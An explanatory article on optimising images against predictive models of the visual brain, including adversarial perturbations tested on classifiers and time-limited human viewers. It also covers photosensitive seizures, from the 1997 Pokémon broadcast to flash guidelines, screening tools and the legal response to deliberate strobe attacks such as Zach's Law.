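# Optimising images against predictive models of the brain and human perception

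## The visual system, predictive models and how an image is optimised

Neuroscientists study vision by showing pictures to an animal or a person and recording how the brain responds. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from a cat's visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at one angle and position. Researchers call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. For decades they looked for preferred stimuli by trying out pictures, guided by intuition and some luck. Since about 2018 they have also been able to compute preferred stimuli. A model predicts how strongly a neuron, a brain region or a person will respond to a picture, and an algorithm alters the picture until the predicted response stops rising.

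The same procedure can produce an image that makes a neuron respond more strongly than photographs do, or a faint change to a photograph that alters how a computer or a person labels it. It also matters for safety, because flashing or patterned images can set off seizures in some viewers, and companies and researchers now train image generators to raise scores based on human responses.

### From the retina to inferior temporal cortex

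The retina turns light into neural signals, which pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain. Signals used for object recognition then travel forward through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). This chain of cortical areas is called the ventral stream, and most detailed knowledge of it comes from monkeys. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) estimate that signals take about 10 milliseconds to get from one area to the next and that IT is active about 100 milliseconds after the image reaches the eye.

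Each neuron responds only to light from a limited part of the scene, its receptive field. Receptive fields get larger along the stream, and the features that drive the cells get more complex. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* describes the sequence as oriented edges in V1, the curvature of an object's outline in V4, and more complex shapes in IT. IT neurons are rarely detectors for one object. DiCarlo and colleagues show a typical cell that responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object pictures and fell below its background rate for others. No obvious feature explains either group, so guessing the best picture for such a cell by hand is nearly impossible.

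IT also matters for what an animal sees. A weighted sum of the activity of a few hundred IT neurons is enough to identify an object despite changes in its position and size. When experimenters stimulated IT neurons artificially, monkeys' reports of complex objects shifted in a predictable direction. An image that changes IT activity could therefore plausibly change perception. The likely human counterpart of IT is the lateral occipital cortex and its surroundings, though the match between the species is uncertain.

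### What spikes, multi-unit activity and fMRI measure

Neurons send information along the stream as spikes, brief electrical pulses. Experimenters usually count a neuron's spikes over tens or hundreds of milliseconds after an image appears and treat that count as the neuron's response. The count varies between showings of the same image, so they average it over repeats.

An electrode tip close to one neuron can pick up that neuron alone. More often it records multi-unit activity, the combined spiking of a small population of neurons around the tip. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) estimates that these neurons lie within 100 to 300 micrometres. A neural site is one recording point on an electrode, whether it picks up one neuron or several. For long experiments, surgeons implant grids of electrodes in a monkey, which then looks at thousands of photographs over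 many days.

Implanting electrodes in people is seldom justifiable, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, which are an indirect and delayed measure of neural activity. According to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, the signal peaks four to five seconds after the event, and each voxel, the small volume that yields one measurement, is typically several millimetres across. Each measurement therefore combines the activity of very many neurons.

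The blood signal also reflects more than neurons' spikes. Logothetis describes cases in which it stayed at full strength after spiking had stopped, because input to the area and processing within it continued. Under ordinary conditions, the blood signal and spiking are correlated. For V1, *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* gives a squared correlation of 0.73 between the blood signal and multi-unit spiking, compared with 0.91 for the slower electrical fields that reflect input. A designed image that increases the blood signal in a region has probably raised neural activity there, but the scan does not show which neurons fired and cannot always distinguish excitation from inhibition.

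### How researchers build an encoding model

An encoding model predicts how a neuron, a brain region or a whole brain responds to an image. Some papers call a detailed encoding model a digital twin. Brain recordings are too scarce to train a large network from scratch, so researchers usually reuse a network already trained for a visual task, typically naming the objects in photographs. Each layer of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. Early layers detect edges, and later layers detect object parts and whole objects.

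The researchers then show the same pictures to the animal or person, record the responses, and fit a linear readout, which gives every feature a weight:

$$\hat{y}(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat{y}(x)$ the predicted response. The features often far outnumber the recorded images. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used about 78,000 features for each frame of film. With so many weights to adjust, a model can fit its recordings perfectly and still fail on the next picture. Ridge regression reduces this danger by adding a penalty for large weights to the squared error:

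$$\min_{w,b} \sum_x \big(y(x) - \hat{y}(x)\big)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A larger $\alpha$ keeps the weights smaller. In the standard recipe the borrowed network itself stays fixed.

Researchers test the model on held-out images, which were not used to fit it. They correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones and then correct for noise. If a neuron's response to the same image varies between presentations, no model can predict it perfectly. The repeatability of the responses sets a limit called the noise ceiling. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports median noise ceilings of 0.71 and 0.83 for IT recordings from two monkeys that viewed 22,248 object photographs.

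Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 IT sites and predicted the responses using features from a network they had optimised for object recognition without any neural data. The network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its middle layers predicted V4 well. Across thousands of candidate networks, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT responses better.

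Current models do better. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) reports a noise-corrected correlation of 0.80 with a linear readout and 0.85 with a more elaborate one on a large set of monkey recordings from V1, V4 and IT. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of human fMRI responses to photographs, the figures are 0.69 and 0.72. A correlation of 0.80 corresponds to about 64% of the explainable variance, which leaves about a third of the neurons' repeatable behaviour unpredicted. Using a larger borrowed network no longer helps much, but recording more responses does, so the quality of a model depends heavily on how much response data its builders can collect.

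### Searching for the image with the highest response

With a model $f$ in hand, one can ask which image $x$ gives the highest prediction:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

This search is called activation maximisation. The target $f$ may be a model's prediction of one neuron's response, a region's average response, or a human rating. A computer can screen existing photographs for the one with the highest $f$. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* screened more than a million per neuron in monkey V1 and V4. But the best photograph in a collection may score well below the best possible image, so most researchers synthesise an image instead.

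The most direct method works on the pixels. Software calculates, for every pixel, how much the prediction would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This list of slopes is the gradient, $\nabla f$. The algorithm adds a small multiple of it to the image and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla f(x_t)$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Shinkle and Lescroart began with random noise and took 2,500 such steps for each image.

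Without constraints, the method tends to produce images that people can't recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of an image optimised for a network's "bell pepper" output. The finished image activated that output strongly and the network classified it as a pepper, but to a person it looked like fine-grained static. Blurring the image between steps, or penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, makes the results easier to interpret. These measures correct only local texture, so the picture may still contain scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one.

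A generative prior deals with this by changing what the algorithm searches. An image generator $G$ turns a short code $h$ into a picture, and the search adjusts the code:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h f(G(h))$$

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) introduced deep generator networks for this purpose. Nguyen and colleagues' generator takes a code of 4,096 numbers. The space of possible codes is the generator's latent space, and a step within it changes many pixels together, so the picture stays coherent. However, the search can find only images the generator can produce. A generator trained on photographs of objects will tend to produce object-like pictures, which are easier to recognise but are weaker evidence that the target responds to objects as such.

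Both methods need a model, because a living neuron provides no gradient. Gradient-free search needs only a measured response to each image. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evaluated XDream, which combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm. XDream starts with 20 random codes, turns them into images and records the response to each. The genetic algorithm then proposes 20 new codes, favouring variations on those that produced strong responses. An experiment of 500 rounds takes 10,000 image presentations, which is feasible in a neuroscience laboratory.

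Xiao and Kreiman tried this on artificial units, where they could compare the evolved images with more than 1.4 million photographs. For a unit that responds to goldfish, the best photograph scored 40.55 and the evolved image scored 72.42. This was an easier test than a brain, because an artificial unit always gives the same response to the same image, unlike a neuron. The generator also worked for units in a network trained on scenes instead of objects, so its training pictures did not limit it severely.

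The procedure is a closed-loop experiment when a live subject's responses determine which images that subject sees next. The algorithm can use a rating or a click as the score just as well as a firing rate.

### Small changes within a budget

Activation maximisation usually lets the picture become anything. An adversarial perturbation starts from a real image and may change it only a little. The search is for the best change $\delta$ whose size stays within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

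$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} f(x + \delta)$$

When the aim is to fool a classifier, $f$ is the classifier's error or its score for a chosen wrong label. In one early example, a network labelled a photograph of a school bus "ostrich" after a slight change to the image.

The result depends on how one measures the size of a change to the image. The $l_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The $l_\infty$ norm (l-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose an image has four pixels, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a model predicts a neuron's firing rate from them. The slopes in the table give the predicted extra spikes per second for each added grey level.

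| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | $l_2$ norm | $l_\infty$ norm | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grey level | 100 | 120 | 90 | 60 | | | |
| Slope | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | | | |
| Best change, $l_2$ budget of 9 | +2 | −4 | +5 | +6 | 9 | 6 | 8.1 |
| Best change, $l_\infty$ budget of 4 | +4 | −4 | +4 | +4 | 8 | 4 | 6.8 |

Under the $l_2$ budget, the best change is proportional to the slopes, so the pixels that affect the prediction most change the most. This change has length $\sqrt{4+16+25+36} = 9$ and raises the prediction by $0.4+1.6+2.5+3.6 = 8.1$ spikes per second. Under the $l_\infty$ budget, each pixel may change by up to 4 levels, so the best change moves every pixel by the full 4 in the direction that raises the prediction. The total rise is $4 \times (0.2+0.4+0.5+0.6) = 6.8$ spikes per second.

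Real images have far more pixels, and the small effects add up. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels holds 154,587 numbers. If the slopes averaged only 0.0001 in size, a shift of 4 levels in each number would still raise the prediction by about 62 spikes per second, as long as the slopes stayed the same. In practice they change as the image changes, so the usual algorithm, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

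Neither norm measures what a person notices. The same four-level shift may be visible in a clear sky but invisible in gravel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the $l_\infty$ budget in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* but called for fuller measures of perceptual similarity.

Their main subject was how to train a network that such changes cannot easily fool. They wrote the task as a minimax problem:

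$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training examples. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change to each training image within the budget. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those altered images. Training alternates between the two and produces a robustly trained model. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. The protection was partial and applied to the budget used in training. But the faint noise that fools an ordinary network works less well on a robust one, so a perturbation has to alter the picture in some other way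 to change the network's output.

### From the model to the viewer

Every search described here except the gradient-free one optimises a prediction. An image transfers if it was optimised against one system but also affects another, such as a different network or a person. The effect is often weaker on the second system. The CIFAR10 network that scored 46% under direct attack scored over 64% when the attacker had no direct access to it.

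An image optimised against a model may not affect a brain as predicted, because optimisation leads to images unlike any the model was fitted on. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), images synthesised for three human visual areas had predicted responses 6.5 to 10.3 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 2.5 for the best natural photograph. Those figures are extrapolations that nobody had yet checked in a scanner. Searching for the maximum predicted response also favours images whose response the model overestimates. In the 2019 experiments on monkey V4, prediction accuracy fell from nearly 90% on natural images to about 54% on synthetic ones, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*.

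Such failures are a matter of degree. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that a model of mouse visual cortex fitted to natural video also accurately predicted responses to noise patterns and still images. Shinkle and Lescroart found that images computed from one group's brain data also activated several of the targeted regions in other people. But a stronger response in a region need not change what the viewer sees or does. At each of these steps, only measurement can show whether the image that is best for the model also affects the viewer's brain, perception or behaviour.

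## Seizures triggered by images: the 1997 broadcast and what followed

In people with photosensitive epilepsy, flashing lights or bold patterns can set off a seizure, in which large groups of neurons fire together and disrupt movement, awareness or both. Doctors knew of this harmful effect long before anyone built an encoding model. The best-known outbreak followed a television cartoon in Japan in December 1997. Its animators accidentally hurt hundreds of children, without using AI or a model of the brain.

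### The Pokémon broadcast

On 16 December 1997, about 7 million Japanese children were watching an episode of *Pokémon* when the screen flashed between two colours for about four seconds during a rocket-launch scene. *Concern of Photosensitive Seizures Evoked by 3D Video Displays or Virtual Reality* (Tychsen and Thio, 2020) reports that 685 viewers went to hospital with suspected seizures and that 150 of them stayed for observation.

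Some of the 685 turned out not to have had a seizure. *Photosensitive Epilepsy and Image Safety* (Harding and Harding, 2007) puts the number of definite seizures at 560. Of those 560 people, 76% had never had a seizure before, so only about 134 could have known from an earlier seizure that they were at risk.

The rate per viewer depends on which of these counts one uses:

| Count | People | Share of 7 million viewers | About one in |
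|---|---|---|---|
| Went to hospital | 685 | 0.0098% | 10,200 |
| Had a definite seizure | 560 | 0.0080% | 12,500 |
| Stayed in hospital for observation | 150 | 0.0021% | 46,700 |

Tychsen and Thio calculated their rate from the 150 who stayed in hospital. That rate is probably too low, because a child can have a seizure and go home the same day. Researchers studying Aichi prefecture concluded that 98% of the children who came to hospital with symptoms had had a seizure, and they estimated a much higher rate of 0.02%, or one viewer in 5,000. The medical evidence therefore fits a rate between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 12,500. The risk to each child was small, but the scene hurt hundreds because millions saw it.

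Other reports put the number of children who fell ill much higher, at more than 12,000. Radford and Bartholomew argue in *Pokémon Contagion* that photosensitive epilepsy explains only a tiny fraction of these cases, and that most of the rest were mass psychogenic illness, meaning real symptoms brought on by anxiety, in this case after dramatic news coverage. An official Japanese report found that over 10% of viewers had some symptom, such as headache or dizziness. If that rate applied to the whole audience, about 700,000 children would have been affected. Some of them may have had migraine or motion sickness.

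The press coverage also complicates the count. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) recounts that news programmes showed the clip again that evening, and more people then sought medical help. Some of them may have been anxious, but others may have had real seizures from the repeated clip. These doubts affect the figure of 12,000 much more than the 560 cases that doctors classed as definite seizures.

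For most of the children, the seizure was not the start of a lasting illness. In one follow-up, only 27% had another within five years. HealthDay's *Epilepsy Predisposed Kids to Pokémon Seizures* reports that many of those who did already had a diagnosis of epilepsy, and that the researchers thought others would probably have developed it without seeing the programme. The broadcast seems mainly to have triggered seizures in children who were already susceptible.

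### How an image can set off a seizure

Doctors test for photosensitivity by flashing a lamp at a series of rates while electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG). In a susceptible person, the flashes may evoke a photoparoxysmal response, an abnormal pattern of sharp spikes and slow waves. A common scale divides this response into four grades. In the mildest, which doctors now regard as normal, the spikes stay at the back of the head, over the visual cortex. In the most severe, the abnormal waves appear across the whole brain.

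A photoparoxysmal response can occur without a seizure. In *Visually sensitive seizures*, a review for the US charity the Epilepsy Foundation, Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022) give estimates of 0.3% to 8% for how many people without epilepsy show the response. Most of them never have a seizure, and in one group followed to the age of 20, only 3% developed epilepsy. The response and a seizure are not always clearly distinct, however. Patients in one experiment were slower at a simple movement task while the abnormal pattern lasted, and the experimenters argued that these episodes were brief, unnoticed seizures.

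The full mechanism is still unknown. The 2022 review concludes that the abnormal response appears only when the image drives a large response in the visual cortex and the neurons involved fire synchronously.

There is good evidence that the visual cortex of photosensitive people is unusually excitable. High-contrast images produce larger electrical responses in them than in other people. They are also more likely than other people with epilepsy to see flashes of light when given a weak magnetic pulse over the back of the head. One possible cause is a fault in gain control, the process that normally keeps a neuron's response from growing in proportion to an image's contrast.

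A large brain response alone is not enough to trigger a seizure. Stripes that drift steadily in one direction can cause discomfort and a strong blood-oxygen signal without setting off a seizure, presumably because the neurons they excite don't fire together. Consistent with this, a small study found that fast EEG rhythms in ten photosensitive patients became more closely aligned just before the abnormal response began, compared with eight people without the condition.

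The amount of cortex involved also matters. Each part of the visual field maps onto its own patch of the visual cortex, so a larger flashing area excites more tissue. The abnormal activity begins when the synchronised excitation covers more than a critical area, which differs from person to person. Brain scans suggest that the activity then spreads from the visual cortex to the parietal and frontal lobes. The thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, was involved only when the response led to a convulsion.

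Still images can also trigger seizures. In 1953 a doctor described a boy who had seizures when he looked at striped curtains or his father's tie. Stripes probably have this effect because many neurons in V1 respond to edges at a particular angle. A bold, regular pattern repeats the same edge over a wide area, so it excites many similar neurons at once. A natural scene contains edges of many angles and sizes, so it spreads the activity more evenly.

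Bold stripes and flicker also affect people without photosensitive epilepsy, causing visual discomfort and a large blood-oxygen response but not seizures. So a picture can drive the visual cortex very strongly and leave most people unharmed. It is dangerous for a few because their brains fail to contain the response.

### Who is susceptible

The usual estimate, from British studies of the 1990s, is that one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. It is uncertain because few people have an EEG unless they have already had a seizure. If that rate held among the *Pokémon* viewers, about 1,750 of the 7 million had the condition, and roughly a third of them had a definite seizure that brought them to hospital.

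Susceptibility to these seizures depends strongly on age. In Britain, doctors diagnosed 1.1 new cases a year per 100,000 people overall, but 5.7 per 100,000 among those aged 7 to 19. EEG recordings show a similar peak. Among children who had an EEG, the photoparoxysmal response appeared in 1% of those under 5, 3.5% of those aged 5 to 10 and 4.6% of those aged 10 to 15. It appeared in 1.2% of recordings from patients over 15 with epilepsy. The 1997 broadcast was a children's cartoon, so it reached the most susceptible age group.

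The condition is about twice as common in females as in males, and it runs in families. If one identical twin is photosensitive, the other almost always is too. Specialists disagree about how many people grow out of it. Harding and Harding say 25%, while Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Frequently asked questions and answers on Visually-Provoked (Photosensitive) epilepsy*, say about half. The lower figure comes from a 1997 study that is hard to interpret because it included many relatives of patients and counted mild EEG spikes as continuing photosensitivity.

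Most people with epilepsy can watch flashing images without having a seizure. Around 3.5% are photosensitive, according to *Creating accessible visual content for people with epilepsy*, by the charity Epilepsy Action. But people who are susceptible often don't know it, as the *Pokémon* figures show, so safeguards that depend on the viewer's caution will miss many of them.

### Limits on flashing

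In 1993 a television advertisement for instant noodles caused seizures in at least three people in Britain, and the country's television regulator responded with the first guidelines on flashing images. Japanese broadcasters adopted similar guidelines after the *Pokémon* episode and added rules on flashes of deep red, which can be risky even when the brightness barely changes.

Jordan and Vanderheiden compare the five main sets of guidelines now in use. All of them limit how often the picture may flash and how much of it may do so:

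| Guideline | Applies to | Flashes allowed in any one second | Largest flashing area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | UK television | 3 | 25% of the screen |
| International Telecommunication Union | Broadcasts in many countries | 3 | 25% of the screen |
| Japanese broadcasters | Japanese television | Usually 3, with a short exception for moderate changes | 25% of the screen |
| International Organization for Standardization | Images and video on display screens | 3 | 25% of the screen |
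| World Wide Web Consortium | Web content | 3 | 25% of any 10-degree patch of the viewer's visual field |

The guidelines also define how large a change in brightness counts as a flash, and some restrict bold stripes. Laws in the United States and the European Union extend the web standard beyond websites to software and electronic documents that governments buy.

These limits reduce the risk without removing it. Researchers have estimated what share of photosensitive people would still respond if a broadcaster obeyed only one limit and the flashing was otherwise as strong as possible. The area limit on its own would leave 39% of them at risk, the brightness limit 7% and the flash-rate limit about 3%. If the three act independently, the share still at risk when a broadcaster obeys all of them is

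$$0.39 \times 0.07 \times 0.03 \approx 0.0008$$

or just under 0.1%. A published model of the British guidelines of 2001 arrived at about the same figure. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Most experiments varied one property at a time, so nobody knows well how they combine. The Epilepsy Foundation's experts made a far more cautious estimate in 2005, that keeping within such limits would protect at least two-thirds of susceptible people.

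Experience since the 1990s suggests that the guidelines work. Wilkins, Emmett and Harding, in *Characterizing the patterned images that precipitate seizures and optimizing guidelines*, state that these guidelines reduced the number of seizures in Britain and Japan. Some of the improvement may be due to better screens, though, because television sets changed over the same years. The old cathode-ray sets flickered whatever the programme and gave off more deep red light than current screens. In a study of 13 photosensitive children, those who had seizures during the *Pokémon* episode came from homes with sets that emitted more of this light. However, phones can now be much brighter than the screens the guidelines assume.

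Broadcasters still occasionally break the limits. Jordan and Vanderheiden found 30 cases in Ofcom's published decisions from 2005 to 2021. In the worst British incident, in 2007, 30 people complained of seizures after television showed a promotional film for the London Olympics. Viewers made 80% of the complaints that led to Ofcom's findings.

The same film can also pass under one set of guidelines and fail under another, because their limits differ. In April 2024 the phone company O2 showed an advertisement that had passed the standard British test. People with epilepsy objected to its flashing lights, and O2 withdrew it. The advertisement then failed the Japanese version of the test, though that doesn't prove it would have caused seizures.

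Other products fall outside the broadcast rules. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children*, a case report, describes two children who had seizures from a toy pen with a flashing light. At least one of them had unrecognised epilepsy. Tychsen and Thio searched the medical literature and found no report of a seizure from a virtual reality headset, even though headsets fill most of the visual field. Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and colleagues say that headsets and screens are not dangerous in themselves, although what they show can be.

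### Automatic screening and dimming

An inspector needs 30 to 60 minutes to check one minute of suspect video by eye, frame by frame. Software does this automatically. It measures how much each part of the picture changes in brightness or colour from one frame to the next, adds up the area that changes together and counts the flashes within each second. If a sequence exceeds the limits, the program marks it so that an editor can darken it, slow it down or cut it.

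The best-known program, the Harding Flash and Pattern Analyzer, has been on sale to broadcasters and game companies since 2001. The University of Maryland offers a free tool for web content, and in 2023 Apple and the game company Electronic Arts each released open-source software for the same purpose. The video platform TikTok screens uploads automatically and lets users skip the clips it flags.

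Other tools change the picture on the viewer's device. In 2022, Zoom added a function that dims flashing in shared screens. Apple followed in 2023 with a setting that dims flashing lights on its phones, computers and television devices. An early filter of this kind, which smoothed rapid changes between frames, prevented the photoparoxysmal response in 11 photosensitive patients. Barbu, Banda and Katz trained a neural network to turn hazardous video into a safer version. They had untrained observers rate the results but did not check them against the guidelines, so the network's value for patients is unproven.

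Dimming helps people who know they are photosensitive and have turned it on. Screening before release also protects everyone else, which matters because three-quarters of those affected may have had no warning. Viewers can't rely on looking away, because a person takes at least 160 milliseconds to react, during which a fast video shows about nine frames. Covering one eye helps many patients, since most are sensitive only when both eyes see the flashes.

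In February 2026 the Epilepsy Foundation published a consensus, *Visually-provoked seizures* (Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), to replace its 2005 advice. It is written for patients, doctors, designers, architects and regulators. The panel advises designers of games, films, television, web video and virtual reality to avoid bright flashing patterns, repeated colour flashes and certain stripes, whether still or moving, and tells architects that some striped surfaces in buildings can provoke seizures. Software or a trained inspector can find the dangerous sequences, the panel says, and some countries already require such checks. The consensus is expert opinion rather than a systematic review, but it shows that specialists still regard dangerous images as a class that people can recognise and test for.

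The same tests work on AI-generated video, because an analyser examines only the finished frames. Whether anyone runs them depends on where the video appears. British broadcasters have to meet Ofcom's code however the video was made, and TikTok screens uploaded clips. A clip watched in a generator's own app gets neither check unless the company behind the app adds one. Video made on demand is also harder to screen in advance. Games already pose this problem, because the computer creates their pictures during play and a tester can't inspect every possible sequence.

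### Deliberate attacks

In 2008, attackers tried to harm people with epilepsy by posting flashing animations on the Epilepsy Foundation's online forums.

The best-documented attack on one person took place on 15 December 2016. Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist known to have epilepsy, received a Twitter message with an animated strobe image and the words "You deserve a seizure for your post." He had a seizure as soon as he saw it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Arrested for Cyberstalking*. Investigators traced the message to John Rayne Rivello and found other messages from his account that included "I know he has epilepsy" and "I hope this sends him into a seizure."

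American courts had to handle the attack under laws written for other kinds of harm. Federal prosecutors charged Rivello with cyberstalking but later dropped the charge, as the ABA Journal reported in *Federal prosecutors drop charges against man accused of causing a journalist's seizure*. A Texas grand jury indicted him for assault. Roberts (2017) quotes the indictment, which listed a tweet, a GIF (a short looping animation), an electronic device and Rivello's hands as a deadly weapon. Three years after the attack, he was expected to plead guilty to aggravated assault, but the court postponed the hearing, according to FOX 4's *Man expected to plead guilty for sending tweet that caused journalist's seizure*.

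Eichenwald also sued Rivello in a federal court in Maryland. Rivello asked the judge to dismiss the case, but the judge dismissed only one claim and called the GIF "a physical tool", as Vogeler recounts in *No, You Can't Cyberzap People*. Rivello then agreed to pay $100,000, and the court entered final judgment in September 2020 (Mealey's, 2020). Both the grand jury and the judge treated the image as a physical means of causing injury, not as an ordinary threat or insult.

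Later attackers targeted whole groups. In 2019, they posted flashing animations on Twitter using the Epilepsy Foundation's name and hashtags to reach the charity's followers. In 2020, attackers filled the Twitter profile of the Epilepsy Society, a British charity, with flashing images while Zach Eagling, an eight-year-old with epilepsy and cerebral palsy, was raising money for it with a sponsored walk. Zach was unharmed, but other people with epilepsy reported seizures after looking at the fundraiser online, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025).

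### The British offence

Zach, his mother and the Epilepsy Society then campaigned for a specific offence. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, supported the idea in July 2021, and Parliament made it law two years later, as the charity describes in *#ZachsLaw*. The offence, widely known as Zach's Law, is in section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. It came into force on 31 January 2024 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

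The section covers anyone who sends flashing images electronically, intending them to harm a person with epilepsy. The sender need not have a particular victim in mind if it was foreseeable that a person with epilepsy would see the message. Harm includes alarm or distress as well as a seizure, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone had a seizure. A separate offence covers showing someone the images on a device, for example by holding up a phone.

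The Act defines flashing images as images that carry a risk of causing a seizure in a person with photosensitive epilepsy who views them. The definition has no technical thresholds and does not depend on how the images were made, so it covers both AI-generated animations and edited film clips. Because the offence requires intent, it would not apply to an accident like the *Pokémon* broadcast. Under the Act, the company whose service carries a message does not count as its sender. Broadcasting rules and screening are still used to prevent accidental harm, and separate rules cover manipulative AI.

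Prosecutions under section 183 appear to be rare, if there have been any. The European Audiovisual Observatory's account of the Act's new offences mentions the jailing of Karn Statham, but his case concerned threatening messages and repeated visits to a woman's home.

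## The first adversarial images tested on people, 2018 to 2020

In early 2018, nobody had thoroughly tested whether adversarial perturbations could fool people, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Most researchers assumed that the perturbations fooled only machines. In the standard example, a network labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small to alter any pixel value in an ordinary image file, but people still saw a panda.

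There were already reasons to suspect that adversarial images could affect people too. Perturbations often transfer between networks with different designs or training images, and an image that fools five networks at once is more likely to fool a sixth. Perturbations built to survive changes of viewpoint sometimes even looked meaningful to people. One made a network label a cat as a computer, and the altered picture had visibly computer-like features. A perturbation that fools many networks may do so by changing features that human vision also relies on.

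Elsayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether adversarial images could also fool people. In the first version of their paper, posted in February 2018 as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, they announced "the first adversarial examples designed to fool humans". They later added "time-limited" to the title, which is an important restriction on the result.

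### How the researchers made the images

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection that sorts pictures into 1,000 narrow categories such as dog breeds. The researchers merged some of these into six familiar classes and paired them: cat and dog, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage. They removed photographs whose colour or brightness revealed the class, such as pictures with large green lawns, which almost always showed dogs.

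The aim was to alter a photograph of a cat so that viewers would more often call it a dog. Because a brain provides no gradient, the researchers attacked ten networks together and relied on transfer. They combined the networks' probabilities for each class $y$ given an image $x$:

$$P_{\text{ens}}(y \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log P_k(y \mid x)\Big)$$

This is a geometric mean. It drops sharply if even one network gives the target class a probability near zero, so the search favours changes that work on all ten.

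They also added a layer in front of each network to imitate the retina. Human vision is sharp at the centre of gaze and gets coarser towards the edges, whereas a network receives the whole picture at full resolution. The layer blurred each point according to its angle from the centre, using measurements from macaque monkeys and the viewer's distance from the screen. Without it, the search could have used its limited changes to the image on fine detail near the edges that a viewer's eye can't resolve.

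The search then moved each colour value in steps of 2 levels, within an $l_\infty$ budget of 32 levels, about an eighth of the full range. A viewer could notice a change of this size. The researchers chose a large budget to improve the chance of an effect, but kept it small enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the original object.

They kept only images that fooled all ten networks, then tested them on two networks they had not used in the search. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

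### The task and its controls

The 38 participants came from the researchers' own institute, though none worked on projects with the team. Each sat 61 centimetres from a fast screen in a dim room and looked at a cross in the middle. A picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, followed for 20 milliseconds each to interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

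The pictures belonged to four conditions, which the table illustrates for the cat and dog pair.

| Condition | Picture | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A cat | How often people err without any perturbation |
| Adversarial | A cat with a perturbation towards "dog" | Whether the perturbation adds errors |
| Flipped | A cat with the same perturbation upside down | Whether any visual noise of this kind would add as many |
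| Neither answer correct | An aeroplane with a perturbation towards "cat" or "dog" | Whether the perturbation steers the choice |

The flipped condition is needed because any visible noise makes a picture harder to recognise. Turning the perturbation upside down keeps its strength and texture but breaks its match with the edges and surfaces of the photograph. The two test networks' answers changed on at most 1.5% of flipped images, which confirms that the perturbation's effect depends on that match.

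The last condition tests whether perturbations do more than hide the correct answer. If a perturbation only hid a cat's face, people would still answer "dog" more often, because "dog" is the only other button. When the picture shows an aeroplane, there is no correct answer to hide. The researchers perturbed half of these pictures towards each class, so a perturbation with no influence on people would match their choices half the time. They allowed slightly larger perturbations here, of up to 40 levels, and accepted images that fooled at least seven of the ten networks.

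### How large the effect was

In the condition with no correct answer, people chose the target class more often than chance in all three pairs. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It was clearest in quick responses and was not statistically significant in the slowest third of trials.

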